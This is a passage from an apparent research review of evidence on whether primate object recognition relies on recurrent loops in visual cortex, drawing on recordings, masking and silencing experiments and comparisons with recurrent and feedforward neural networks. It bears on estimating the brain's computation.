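Sugase and colleagues (1999), in *Global and fine information coded by single neurons in the temporal visual cortex*, showed monkeys geometric shapes and the faces of people and monkeys with various expressions. They calculated how much a neuron's firing reduced the uncertainty about what was on the screen. The earliest firing distinguished human faces, monkey faces and shapes. The same neurons began to carry information about the individual or the expression 51 ms later on average, at about 142 ms rather than 91 ms. They speculated that the coarse information might act as a "header" that prepares other areas for the details.

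*Dynamic shape synthesis in posterior inferotemporal cortex* (Brincat and Connor, 2006) reports that when neurons in posterior inferotemporal (IT) cortex respond to simple shapes, they at first carry information only about separate pieces of the outline. Information about particular combinations of pieces then builds up over about 60 ms. *Transformation of shape information in the ventral pathway* (Connor, Brincat and Pasupathy, 2007) describes one such neuron. About 100 ms after a shape appeared, it responded to either of two inward curves alone and to both together, but by 200 ms it responded only when both were present.

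In a simplified form of their model, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if the corresponding curve is present and 0 if it is absent. The neuron's response $r$ is then roughly

$$r_{\text{early}} = a x_1 + b x_2, \qquad r_{\text{late}} = c\,x_1 x_2$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive constants. The early sum is ambiguous because one curve is enough to produce a response. The late product is zero unless both curves are present, so it identifies the combination.

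This sharpening probably also occurs outside IT. *Temporal dynamics of 2D and 3D shape representation in macaque visual area V4* (2006) interprets recordings from V4, together with earlier results, as evidence of a coarse-to-fine process distributed across visual cortex. Responses in V2, and in V1 of one monkey, changed over time in largely similar ways.

Recordings from single neurons in people show the same order for faces. According to *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex*, activity in a face-selective part of the temporal lobe distinguished faces from places first, then familiar from unfamiliar faces, and finally one picture from another.

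How much of the response to compare with a classifier depends on which of these distinctions the task requires. The first part of the response may be enough to tell whether a picture shows a face, but an estimate based on that part alone would leave out some of the processing needed to tell whose face it is.

### Preferences that reverse

A neuron might become more selective because it is completing its initial computation, but this less easily explains why a neuron would come to prefer a stimulus it at first responded to less.

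In *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream*, Issa, Cadieu and DiCarlo (2018) recorded from face-selective regions in posterior, central and anterior IT. They rearranged the eyes, nose and mouth within the outline of a monkey's face, and kept 21 images that at first drove posterior IT almost as strongly as the whole face did. Eight of these images were consistent with a face seen from the front, and the other 13 had inconsistent arrangements, such as a single eye in the middle.

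In anterior IT, 78% of the sites preferred the face-like images, both early (60 to 90 ms) and late (100 to 130 ms). In posterior IT, the proportion fell from 66% early to 34% late. Posterior IT's response to the face-like images dropped by 18%, while its response to the other images hardly changed.

Issa and colleagues suggest that part of the posterior response represents errors: higher-level neurons predict where the parts of a face should be, and the response to a part shrinks when the prediction fits. As evidence, they report that images that drove central and anterior IT strongly at first tended to produce weak late responses in posterior IT (correlations of −0.52 and −0.36). Posterior IT's own early response was almost uncorrelated with its late one (0.07). Issa and colleagues also built simple models of the response. The preference for face-like images grew with time in models with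 forward connections alone, with inhibition between neighbours, and with feedback that reinforces the current interpretation. Only models with error signals reproduced the fall in preference.

This is good evidence against a simple forward pass but weaker evidence for feedback from higher areas, because the comparison between prediction and input could happen within posterior IT. About 60% of the posterior sites also showed no significant change in preference. The errors might only guide learning, in which case they would not affect Carlsmith's estimate. The best-fitting model did not use feedback to revise its current interpretation, although versions that did also performed well.

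A larger study, *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026), found a faster change. The researchers showed three monkeys more than a thousand human faces and 1,392 other objects for 150 ms each. They recorded from ML, in the middle of IT, and AM, further forward, which are two of the regions in IT that respond most to faces.

They described each image by 60 numbers derived from AlexNet, and modelled a cell's response as

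$$r = \mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{f}$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of 60 numbers and $\mathbf{c}$ is a list of 60 weights. The weights define the cell's preferred axis, which is the direction in which an image has to change to make the cell fire more. If face cells treat faces like any other object, the axis should be the same whether one works it out from faces or from objects.

From 50 to 100 ms, the axes for faces and objects were similar. At about 100 ms, the axis for faces changed across the population in less than 20 ms, while the axis for objects did not. Along the dimensions that best separate faces from other objects, 62% of the ML cells clearly reversed their tuning for faces. In a simplified example, a cell that at first fired more for rounder faces would then fire less for them but still fire more for rounder objects. Cells also began to respond to new features, such as the distance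 between the eyes.

Shi and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the faces from the recordings. With only a few cells, the early response better indicated which face the monkey had seen, but with many cells the late response was better. A decoder trained on one response failed completely on the other.

Shi and colleagues take this as a challenge to the view that core object recognition is mainly feedforward, since a clear face on an empty background is among the easiest things to recognise. I think the challenge applies only to telling faces apart, because the early response already supports face detection. The axis reversed later in AM than in ML, so Shi and colleagues attribute the ML reversal to loops within ML, and they show in a model that inhibition between neighbouring cells can produce such a reversal. If they are right, DiCarlo and colleagues could still be correct that recognition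 needs no long loops between areas.

The order of the two reversals doesn't quite settle this, because AM's initial response might trigger the change in ML even if AM's own axis changes later. Issa and colleagues found correlations between early anterior and late posterior activity that would fit this explanation. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), Doris Tsao, in whose laboratory Shi worked, says that initial findings favour local circuits but that the team lacks "clinching evidence".

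Issa and colleagues saw almost no change of preference in anterior IT, whereas Shi and colleagues found a clear reversal in 57% of AM cells. These results are in some tension, but both could hold because Issa and colleagues compared face-like with jumbled arrangements and looked no later than 130 ms, while Shi and colleagues compared one real face with another. She, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, had already found that the axis for familiar faces changes late in the response.

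### Partly hidden objects and recordings from people

Occlusion, where one object partly hides another, produces some of the longest delays. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* (Kang, Midler and colleagues, 2026) summarises several earlier studies in which responses that distinguish between objects emerged about 50 to 100 ms later when the object was partly hidden, compared with a delay of 30 ms for the average challenge image. The longest of these delays could be long enough for even the full trip from anterior IT back to V1 and up again, which adds roughly 80 to 120 ms.

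Kang and colleagues caution that the delays show only that the processing takes extra time, not that it is recurrent. Their simulations support this, since a sufficiently deep feedforward network recognised hidden objects nearly as well as their best recurrent network. A hidden object also provides less visual evidence, which could slow its recognition even without recurrence.

Most recordings from people are made from outside the head and can't follow individual neurons, but they do show when a particular distinction first appears anywhere in the brain's activity. In *Spatio‐Temporal Decoding of the Navon Task Challenges Rigid Hemispheric Asymmetries in Global–Local Processing*, participants viewed large letters made up of smaller ones. Which side of the visual field the figure appeared on was detectable from about 60 ms. This agrees with earlier results from magnetoencephalography (MEG),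 which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity. In those results, signals arrived in V1 at 50 to 80 ms. The identity of the large letter was detectable from about 140 ms, and detection peaked near 160 and 250 ms.

*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* combines scalp recordings, for precise timing, with brain scans, for location. It reports that the effect of recurrence in early visual cortex peaks at about 100 ms, which agrees with when Wyatte and colleagues say feedback reaches V1. In an object-selective region further along the ventral stream, the effect peaks at about 175 ms and again at about 300 ms. The second peak might reflect the brain filling in missing parts of a picture. The study can't separate loops within visual cortex from feedback that starts elsewhere.

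These times don't translate directly into monkey times. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports that responses in the human fusiform gyrus, part of the ventral stream, start at a median of 138.5 ms, whereas monkey IT starts to respond well before 100 ms. If this is typical, the signals that Thorpe and colleagues saw at 150 ms in people come very soon after much of the temporal lobe has begun to respond. That leaves less time for loops in the fastest human recognition than the monkey recordings suggest, though there is still time for them within a single fixation.

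### Explanations without loops

Information from one picture can reach IT by several forward routes, and some may be slower than others, so a late change in the response could come from signals that took a slower route. Kar and colleagues' controls rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which everything about a challenge image arrives late. It remains possible that both groups of images produce fast and slow signals, but that recognition of the challenge images depends more on the slow ones. The matched timing in V4 makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the overall response can peak at the same time for both groups even if the useful information about challenge images comes later.

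Slower routes are an even more serious possibility for the coarse-to-fine results. Matsumoto, Okada and colleagues (2005), in *Neuronal mechanisms encoding global-to-fine information in inferior-temporal cortex*, considered that either a feedforward model or an attractor network, in which activity circulates until it settles into a stable pattern, could explain Sugase's findings. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* cites the same findings as evidence that identifying individual faces depends on feedback. The 51 ms delay is consistent with both feedforward and recurrent explanations.

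A slow forward route explains the switch that Shi and colleagues found less well. The late signals would have to reverse a cell's existing preferences, and do so only for faces. Delayed inhibition from an earlier area could conceivably do this if it were selective for faces, but loops among the face cells seem a simpler explanation.

Adaptation can also change a response without recurrence. A neuron that has just fired strongly may respond less for a while, which could explain some sharpening. Suppose that each of the two curves in Connor and colleagues' example gives the neuron one unit of input, and that the neuron fires when its input exceeds 0.5. At first it will respond to either curve. If firing raises the threshold to 1.5, it will respond only when both curves are present. A change from responding to either curve to responding only to both is therefore weak evidence for recurrence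 by itself.

Adaptation explains the reversals much less well. Issa and colleagues compared images that had produced similar initial responses at each site, so the neurons should have adapted equally, but posterior IT's preference still shifted away from the face-like images. Shi and colleagues found that some pictures of headless animal bodies caused no switch even though they drove face cells more strongly than some faces did, while some degraded faces caused a switch despite a weak response. Kar and colleagues' controls test adaptation less directly. Around 150 ms, firing was 17% higher for challenge images than for controls, which looks more like additional input than fatigue, but adaptation could still have altered the balance between neurons.

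Finally, part of the delay with hidden objects may arise because neurons are noisy, and a system that gathers evidence over time takes longer when the evidence is weak. This explanation fits Kar and colleagues' results less well. Their classifiers used averaged responses from one 10 ms slice at a time, so they didn't become more accurate merely by collecting more spikes. IT neurons might themselves add up their inputs over time. But the monkeys were equally accurate on the two groups of images, so if the evidence for both had built up at a rate proportional to its final strength, both should have reached the monkeys' level at the same time. Simple accumulation should also strengthen one pattern of activity, but classifiers trained on the early pattern failed on the late one. The reversals are stronger evidence against simple accumulation, because gathering more evidence for a preference shouldn't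 reverse it.

Recurrence is therefore the best explanation of the face results and a likely one for the challenge images, but for coarse-to-fine coding and hidden objects, the delay alone is only weak evidence for recurrence over the alternatives. Kar and colleagues proposed suppressing each candidate circuit separately. If a circuit matters, suppressing it should impair recognition most for the images with the longest solution times.

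## Experiments that interrupt or block later processing

Silencing a circuit takes drugs, cooling or genetic tools, so researchers mostly do it in animals. With human volunteers, they usually interrupt the late response by showing a second picture straight after the first, a method called backward masking. It gives good evidence that processing some images takes more time than the first wave of activity provides, but it can't show which loop, if any, uses the extra time.

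### What a mask interrupts

A mask acts like the next picture in a rapid stream. The activity it evokes never catches up with the front of the picture's first wave of activity, but it can reach an area before feedback about the picture returns there. If the mask follows the picture by 50 ms, each area has about 50 ms to process the picture before the mask's signal arrives. On the monkey timings used above (60 ms to reach V1 and 10 ms for each step between areas), that is enough for two rounds of a 20 ms loop between neighbouring areas, but not for the 80 ms round trip between V1 and anterior IT. An experimenter can interrupt shorter loops by showing the mask sooner, but this also interrupts all the longer ones.

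However, the mask also limits forward processing. The most reliable part of the IT response lasts from 100 to 150 ms after the picture appears, and forward signals alone might produce all of it. If the mask follows the picture by 34 ms, the activity it evokes reaches anterior IT at 134 ms and cuts this period short. Viewers might then do worse only because IT received less forward input.

*Beyond core object recognition* (Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues, 2019) describes an older theory by Breitmeyer and Ganz that explains masking without any loops. The theory assumes that the visual system has a fast channel and a slow one. If the slow channel takes, say, 60 ms longer, the fast signal from a mask shown 50 ms after a picture arrives 10 ms before the picture's slow signal and disrupts it. Macknik and Martinez-Conde give a third account, in which neurons responding to the mask inhibit their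 neighbours within each area. Rajaei and colleagues count this as interference with local recurrence.

The main reply to the forward accounts is that a mask often doesn't make clear pictures harder to recognise. If it mainly damaged the forward signal, it should affect those pictures too.

### Hidden and incomplete objects

Rajaei and colleagues showed 15 people pictures of a camel, a deer, a car or a motorcycle for 34 ms each. Black circles covered none, 60% or 80% of the object. The uncovered objects also had circles around them, so the presence of circles alone could not explain a difference. In half of the trials, a blank screen followed the picture for 17 ms, and then rapidly changing textures appeared for about 100 ms. The researchers recorded brain activity with MEG and, for each millisecond, trained a classifier to tell from the recordings which of two objects the person had seen.

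Without a mask, the classifier began to succeed at 79 ms for uncovered objects, and its accuracy peaked at 139 ms. For objects that were 60% covered, it began to succeed at 123 ms and peaked at 199 ms. The mask made no significant difference for uncovered objects. With the mask, the classifier never did significantly better than chance on the 60% covered objects, and the loss was clearest from 185 to 237 ms. In a separate test, 16 people named the object by pressing one of four keys, and the mask lowered their accuracy only when circles covered part of the object.

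This is fairly good evidence against the idea that the mask damages all forward signals equally, but weaker evidence against slight damage. An uncovered camel provides far more evidence than people need to tell it from a car, so they could lose some and still answer correctly. A covered camel provides less, so the same loss could cause errors. The MEG results partly address this objection, because the recordings could have revealed a loss too small to affect people's answers and did not. But MEG is not very sensitive. With 80% of the object covered, the classifier failed even without a mask, although people still did better than chance.

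Rajaei and colleagues attribute the extra time mostly to local loops, partly because signals from prefrontal cortex usually arrive after 200 ms and partly because the activity stayed near the same sensors from 110 to 200 ms. They add that a mask so soon after the picture probably disrupts fast, local loops. But a mask that early would also arrive before longer loops had finished, so its effect doesn't rule them out.

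Rajaei and colleagues also built a network with loops, which needed 13 rounds to match people's accuracy on objects that were 60% covered and 43 rounds on those 80% covered. AlexNet did much worse than people on both. However, the looped network is ResNet-152, the older classifier in Carlsmith's report, with its layers regrouped into five stages and treated as repeated rounds. An ordinary feedforward classifier with enough layers could therefore recognise these covered objects as well as people did. Rajaei and colleagues accept that the number of processing steps matters for accuracy, whether the steps come from loops or from depth.

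Hanlin Tang and colleagues (2018) removed parts of the object instead of covering them. Volunteers could still recognise objects with less than 15% visible, but a mask largely prevented this. In epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains, responses that distinguished between objects came about 100 ms later for incomplete objects than for whole ones. Rajaei and colleagues found a delay of only about 60 ms, and suggest that a visible obstacle helps because it shows where the missing parts should be.

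Tang and colleagues also found that masking had larger effects where the brain's response took longer, which connects the two kinds of evidence. As with Kar and colleagues' challenge images, though, any slow process would produce the same pattern. Tang and colleagues' feedforward networks performed poorly on incomplete objects but recovered when the researchers added connections that let activity settle into a stored pattern, so a loop of that kind could support this recognition.

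Masking also does more harm when images are hard for reasons other than missing parts. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (2025) reports that masking reduced accuracy for hard image manipulations but not for easy ones. Wyatte and colleagues point to a version of the animal task in which masking did more harm when the animal was further away, and so appeared smaller. Core object recognition is supposed to handle changes in size, so some of it may need more than the first wave.

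### Clear objects under a mask

Masking can also change the brain's response to objects in plain view. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, volunteers saw 24 everyday objects on natural backgrounds for 17 ms each. A mask followed 17 ms or 600 ms later. The longer delay left about the first half-second of processing undisturbed. The volunteers then picked the picture they had just seen from a pair, and were right 79% of the time with the early mask and 88% with the late one.

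Classifiers trained on the scalp recordings did about equally well in the two conditions until around 100 ms, but from 110 ms they did worse with the early mask. The early mask therefore seems to have left the first wave of processing intact, as the reasoning behind masking requires.

The early mask changed the pattern of the later response, so added noise alone is unlikely to explain its effect. The researchers trained a classifier on one mask condition and tested it on the other. If the mask had only added noise, the classifier should still have worked reasonably well, but it did much worse than classifiers trained and tested on the same condition. However, neurons that respond to a mixture of picture and mask could also produce a changed pattern, and the mixing could happen during feedforward processing.

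The researchers compared the brain scans with the eight layers of AlexNet. Activity in LOC (the lateral occipital complex, an object-selective region of the ventral stream) best matched the fourth layer when the mask came early and the eighth when it came late. Early visual cortex best matched the second layer in both cases. Extra time in LOC thus seems to act somewhat like extra layers in a feedforward network. The shift between layers was only modestly significant (p = 0.039), and the researchers did not test whether it helped people recognise the objects.

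### Pictures at 17 milliseconds each

In a rapid stream of pictures, those before and after the target mask it. Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, showed 17 people streams of 11 pictures at 17 or 34 ms each. The sixth picture was one of 12 faces or 12 objects, and viewers had to say whether the stream had included a face. Their d′ was 1.95 at 17 ms per picture and 3.58 at 34 ms. For comparison, the researchers used recordings of people viewing the same 24 pictures one at a time for 500 ms each.

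They measured when the MEG signal best distinguished one picture from another and when it best separated faces from objects. By matching the MEG patterns to brain scans, they also estimated when activity peaked in early visual cortex and in IT.

| Time per picture | Best time for telling pictures apart | Best time for face or object | First peak in early visual cortex | Peak in IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
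| 500 ms | 121 ms | 136 ms | 104 ms | 131 ms |
| 34 ms | 100 ms | 169 ms | 87 ms | 166 ms |
| 17 ms | 96 ms | 197 ms | 80 ms | 195 ms |

Faster picture streams moved the first peak earlier and the category peak later. The first peak probably came earlier because the next picture cut off a response that was still growing. The later category peak is harder to reconcile with a simple forward pass. If faster streams only slowed the signals, both peaks should have moved later, and if the category signal came directly from the first wave, its peak should have stayed close behind the first peak.

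Mohsenzadeh and colleagues conclude that the brain makes up for a shortened first wave with more recurrent processing. A second peak in early visual cortex favors this explanation over a gradual build-up of evidence within IT, which could also explain the late category peak because a briefer picture provides less evidence. In the 34 ms streams, early visual cortex distinguished the target pictures well, then less well, then well again at 169 ms, almost exactly when IT peaked. Feedback would bring the information back to an earlier area, which a build-up of evidence in IT would not do by itself. The 17 ms streams gave a similar second peak at 202 ms, but it was not statistically significant.

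The second peak also suggests that a new picture doesn't erase its predecessor as completely as the timing estimates assumed. By 169 ms, at least two later pictures had reached V1, yet early visual cortex again carried information about the target. A mask may therefore weaken a loop without stopping it, so good performance in a fast stream is poor evidence that the viewer did the task without loops. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues also point out that such performance, which some researchers have taken as support for a single forward pass, depends on how well the pictures in the stream mask one another.

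The viewers of these streams had to detect one face among 11 pictures and could ignore the rest, so their performance at 17 ms per picture does not show that people can recognise 59 pictures a second. Carlsmith's figure of ten images a second is for recognising each image.

### Short glimpses of unusual poses

The result of a fair comparison between a person and a classifier may depend on how long the person sees the image. For *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered three-dimensional models of 51 objects without a background, both upright and turned to odd angles. Twelve people saw each image for 40 ms and another twelve for 150 ms. Each image was followed by a mask of flickering coloured noise for half a second, and then participants chose between two names for the object. Afterwards, everyone repeated the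 task with no time limit and no mask, taking two seconds per image on average.

The researchers gave the same choices to five image classifiers and to several vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
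| Five image classifiers (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

Guesses are right half the time, so these percentages understate the differences. If people either recognise an object or guess, a score of 69.8% means they recognised about 40% of the objects. At 150 ms they recognised about 77%, and without a time limit nearly all of them. The five classifiers recognised about 34%. People therefore lose almost all their advantage over the classifiers when they see an image for only 40 ms before a mask.

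The size of that advantage depends partly on how the researchers chose the images. They used a large EfficientNet model to select the poses, and it had misclassified nearly half of the unusual ones. The other five classifiers scored 54% on those and 80% on the other unusual poses. People with unlimited time scored close to 100% on both groups, so they did better than the classifiers even on the poses that were not chosen because a network had misclassified them.

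Similar accuracy at 40 ms doesn't mean that people were running something like the classifiers' single pass. Ollikka and colleagues compared which images each viewer got wrong, using a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that two viewers both got right or both got wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time should match on 58% of images by chance (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3). If they match on 79%, κ is 0.5. The classifiers agreed with one another significantly more than with the people who had 40 ms. The classifiers seemed to rely on details. For instance, they mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, apparently because of its legs. People relied more on overall shape and struggled with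 a jellyfish that looked like a lampshade. The content of the brain's first wave may therefore differ from that of a classifier's pass, whatever happens later.

Ollikka and colleagues consider several uses for the extra time, including gathering evidence, loops within the visual system, and loops with areas outside it. They argue that outside areas can explain only part of the benefit, because accuracy improves greatly between 40 and 150 ms, before those areas could contribute. This argument treats exposure time as processing time. The signal from a mask shown at 150 ms reaches V1 at about 210 ms on the monkey timings, and later in people. Prefrontal signals that arrive at 150 to 170 ms would therefore arrive before the mask could interrupt processing.

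The improvement from 150 ms to unlimited viewing has further possible causes. People can make several eye movements in two seconds, but 150 ms is too short for a second look. In the unlimited test, people also saw the two names alongside the picture, so they could check it against each name, and they had seen the same images before.

Older work also suggests a process that takes longer for harder images. Ollikka and colleagues cite Pierre Jolicoeur's 1985 finding that the time people take to name a sketch increases in proportion to how far it is turned from upright. They also cite David Mayo and colleagues' *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, which uses viewing time to grade the difficulty of classifier test images.

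Recognising objects in unusual poses no longer separates people from machines. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash practically equalled people who had unlimited time, and newer models have replaced all those in the table. Ollikka and colleagues can't tell whether Gemini succeeded because of its design or its training data, which may have included these same objects, since the three-dimensional models were available online. Still, Gemini had to answer in one or two words, which left little room for reasoning in text. Its success makes it hard to argue that recognising such images requires loops like those in cortex, but it doesn't show that a network as small as EfficientNet-B2 could do the same.

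### Switching off prefrontal cortex

To find out where the late processing happens, researchers have to interfere with the brain directly. In *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Needed by the Primate Ventral Stream*, Kar and DiCarlo (2021) used a drug to silence parts of ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (vlPFC), a region towards the front of the brain that exchanges signals with IT. They recorded from IT while monkeys identified objects.

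Silencing vlPFC made the IT response after 150 ms less informative about the object. The monkeys also made more mistakes on late-solved images, those for which IT activity normally takes longest to identify the object well, by an amount consistent with the loss in IT. In a later conference abstract, Wehrheim and Kar describe the impairment as larger for late-solved images than for others. Both the IT activity and the monkeys' behaviour became more like those of feedforward models.

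This experiment avoids the main objection to masking, because the monkeys saw the same pictures and the drug did not act on the forward route from the eye to IT. A general loss of alertness probably does not explain the result either, since it should have affected early-solved images about as much as late-solved ones. The experiment is the strongest evidence in this section that recognizing some images depends on a signal from beyond the ventral stream.

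How vlPFC contributes is less clear. It might receive an initial estimate of the picture's content from IT and send back a correction, forming a loop between the two areas. Or it might supply steady input that IT's own loops need to work, whatever the picture shows. Silencing vlPFC would remove either contribution, so it can't distinguish between them. Wehrheim and Kar write that the field still lacks a computational account of vlPFC's role.

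The timing also limits how much the result can explain. In Kar and colleagues' earlier recordings, the object in a typical challenge image could be decoded from IT activity at 145 ms, just before the period in which silencing vlPFC caused a deficit. The prefrontal loop probably matters most for the slowest images, and a faster process may account for much of the usual 30 ms delay.

### Shorter loops and other inputs

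Some evidence supports quicker loops nearer the eye. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, a 2019 review of how the brain fills in hidden parts of objects, describes recordings in which V2 neurons responded to hidden objects 30 ms before V1 neurons did. Signals from the eye normally reach V1 first, so the reversed order suggests feedback from V2. According to Mohsenzadeh and colleagues, experiments that silenced brain tissue by cooling it, or disrupted it with magnetic pulses, also support feedback within the first 80 to 150 ms.

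*Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025) used optogenetics, a newer method that can target chosen neurons by making them respond to light, in the visual cortex of mice. The researchers first found V1 neurons that respond to illusory contours, the edges that a viewer perceives between separate shapes although no line is there. When they activated these neurons with light and showed the mouse nothing, the rest of the upper layers of V1 produced the activity pattern that normally accompanies the illusory edge. Layer 4, which receives input from the thalamus, did not represent the edge.

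Connections within V1 are therefore enough to complete a pattern once the right cells are active. Activating neurons that respond to real line segments produced the illusory pattern in higher areas but not in V1. This would fit with higher areas inferring the edge and sending the result back to V1, which then fills in the rest. The experiment does not show that an animal needs this circuit to recognise anything.

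An effect on IT is not always a sign of recurrence, either. In *Posterior Parietal Cortex Drives Inferotemporal Activations During Three-Dimensional Object Vision*, Van Dromme, Premereur and colleagues (2016) silenced part of the parietal lobe in macaques. This area belongs to the dorsal stream, a second visual pathway that supports spatial vision and action. Activity in IT fell, and the animals became worse at judging the three-dimensional structure of objects. The parietal area might produce these effects by passing depth information to IT, without needing a signal back. To show that a region belongs to a loop, researchers need evidence that signals about the picture travel in both directions and that recognition suffers when either direction fails. Silencing only the feedback from IT to V4, or from V4 to V1, while a monkey identifies challenge images would test directly whether those shorter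 loops produce the usual delay.

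## Network models with and without loops

Researchers can remove every loop from a computer model without changing the rest of the network, which is very difficult to do in an animal. They can then train the versions with and without loops on the same pictures. When the networks are small, the version with loops usually does better. But loops also add weights to learn and arithmetic to perform, and either could explain the improvement, so the result depends heavily on what the researchers hold equal between the two versions.

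### A layer with three kinds of input

Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, built small networks that have both lateral and feedback connections. These networks run in discrete time steps. At step $t$, layer $m$ computes its new values $h_m(t)$ as follows:

$$h_m(t) = f\big(W^{\text{fwd}}_m * h_{m-1}(t) + W^{\text{lat}}_m * h_m(t-1) + W^{\text{back}}_m * h_{m+1}(t-1) + b_m\big)$$

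The symbol $*$ means sliding a small grid of weights over a set of maps, as EfficientNet's first layer does. The first term is forward input from the layer below. The second is lateral input from the same layer and the third is feedback from the layer above, both from one step earlier. The constant $b_m$ shifts the total up or down. The function $f$ replaces negative values with zero and then scales each value down when nearby maps are active at the same place.

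Without the lateral and feedback terms, this is an ordinary feedforward layer. Both terms are zero at the first step because there is no earlier activity, so a recurrent network begins with a feedforward pass. The weights are the same at every step.

A single unit is enough to show how unrolling works. Suppose its forward weight is 1, its lateral weight is 0.5 and its input stays at 1. It outputs 1 at the first step, 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 at the second, and 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 at the third. A feedforward chain of three units can produce the same numbers. The first unit outputs 1, and each later unit adds the original input to half of the previous unit's output, giving 1.5 and then 1.75. Each later unit needs its own connection to the original input, which engineers call a skip connection because it bypasses the units in between.

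Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) explain in *Going in circles is the way forward* that any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps can be converted into a feedforward network with identical output. The feedforward network has one copy of every layer for each step, and connections from earlier copies to later ones replace the loops.

Some standard classifiers look much like unrolled recurrent networks. One example is the ResNet family, which includes ResNet-152 and relies on skip connections. According to Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, Liao and Poggio showed that a ResNet is formally equivalent to a recurrent network if certain of its weights are equal. ResNets they trained under that restriction did about as well on standard tests as unrestricted ones. A strictly feedforward classifier may therefore be doing something close to what a recurrent network does.

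### What each step costs

Spoerer and colleagues' 2017 network with both lateral and feedback connections is small. It takes grayscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. Its first layer has 32 maps of 32 by 32 values, its second has 32 maps of 16 by 16, and its ten outputs indicate which digits are present. Every grid of weights is 3 by 3.

In the first layer's lateral connections, each of the 32 maps receives input from all 32 maps through a 3-by-3 grid, which requires 9 × 32 × 32 = 9,216 weights. The network applies these weights at each of 1,024 positions, so it performs 9.4 million multiplications per step for these connections. The second layer's lateral connections, the feedback connections and the forward connections between the two layers also have 9,216 weights each, but each set requires only 2.4 million multiplications because the second layer's maps are smaller. The forward connections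 from the picture add 0.3 million.

The table shows how the totals grow with the number of steps. The unrolled version has separate weights for each copy of a layer, as an ordinary feedforward network would.

| Steps | Weights with loops | Weights when unrolled | Units when unrolled | Multiplications, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37,546 | 9,898 | 41,000 | 2.7 million |
| 2 | 37,546 | 47,000 | 82,000 | 19 million |
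| 4 | 37,546 | 122,000 | 164,000 | 53 million |
| 8 | 37,546 | 270,000 | 328,000 | 120 million |

The recurrent network has the same 37,546 weights and about 41,000 units however long it runs. Its first step takes fewer multiplications than the others because nothing has looped back yet. Each later step adds 16.8 million, so in a long run the total number of multiplications is roughly proportional to the number of steps.

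Adding loops to a network can increase its computation by much more than the number of steps suggests. Four steps take 20 times as many multiplications as one feedforward pass through the same two layers, because the lateral and feedback connections require more arithmetic than the forward ones. Unrolling the network changes how many units and connections it has, but not how many multiplications it takes.

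### A network too large to build

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept that any recurrent network run for a finite number of steps has a feedforward equivalent, but they argue that the equivalent may be unrealistic. For neuroscience, they consider a network realistic if it fits in the animal's head and needs no more layers or processing steps than the animal can accommodate. A modest recurrent network can fail this test once it is unrolled into a feedforward one. Neurons and their connections take up space and require energy to grow and maintain. The animal must also learn the strength of each connection from limited experience or inherit it through a genome of limited capacity.

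A feedforward network is a special case of a recurrent network, one whose loops all have zero weight. This doesn't by itself show that loops are useful.

The saving is possible only when repeating the same operation is useful. A deep network can't be reduced to a few layers with loops if every layer does something different. Joining the pieces of an outline is one operation worth repeating. There are far too many possible outlines for a brain to store a template for each, but they all consist of short edges that continue one another. A network can repeatedly apply one local rule for deciding whether two edges belong together, starting with the clearest pairs and using them to settle the doubtful ones.

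Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argue that recurrent algorithms are fundamentally superior for vision. One reason they suggest is that a network with fewer weights might learn more from limited experience, though they acknowledge that very large feedforward networks often perform surprisingly well on new pictures.

The argument about size is much stronger than the argument about learning. It explains why evolution would favour loops even if a bigger feedforward brain could do everything a brain with loops can. But size limits only what a brain can build. A computer can run the unrolled network with the same arithmetic, so the network's size doesn't rule out using it to estimate FLOP/s.

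### Equal weights or equal arithmetic

The 2017 networks had to recognise a computer-generated digit partly covered by fragments of other digits. With 50 fragments, the feedforward network with two hidden layers was wrong 76% of the time. The recurrent network, which had lateral and feedback connections, was wrong 9% of the time. A feedforward network with twice as many maps had slightly more weights than the recurrent one but was still wrong 68% of the time.

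This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of loops, because the networks were matched only in number of weights. By the same counting as above, the wider feedforward network performs about 10 million multiplications per picture, and the recurrent one performs 53 million over its four steps. The recurrent network also passes its signals through more operations in sequence. Another feedforward network, with 5-by-5 grids instead of 3-by-3 ones, cut the error to 30% with fewer weights than the recurrent network. Spoerer and colleagues suggest that larger grids provide some of the benefit of loops, because both let a unit draw on a wider part of the picture.

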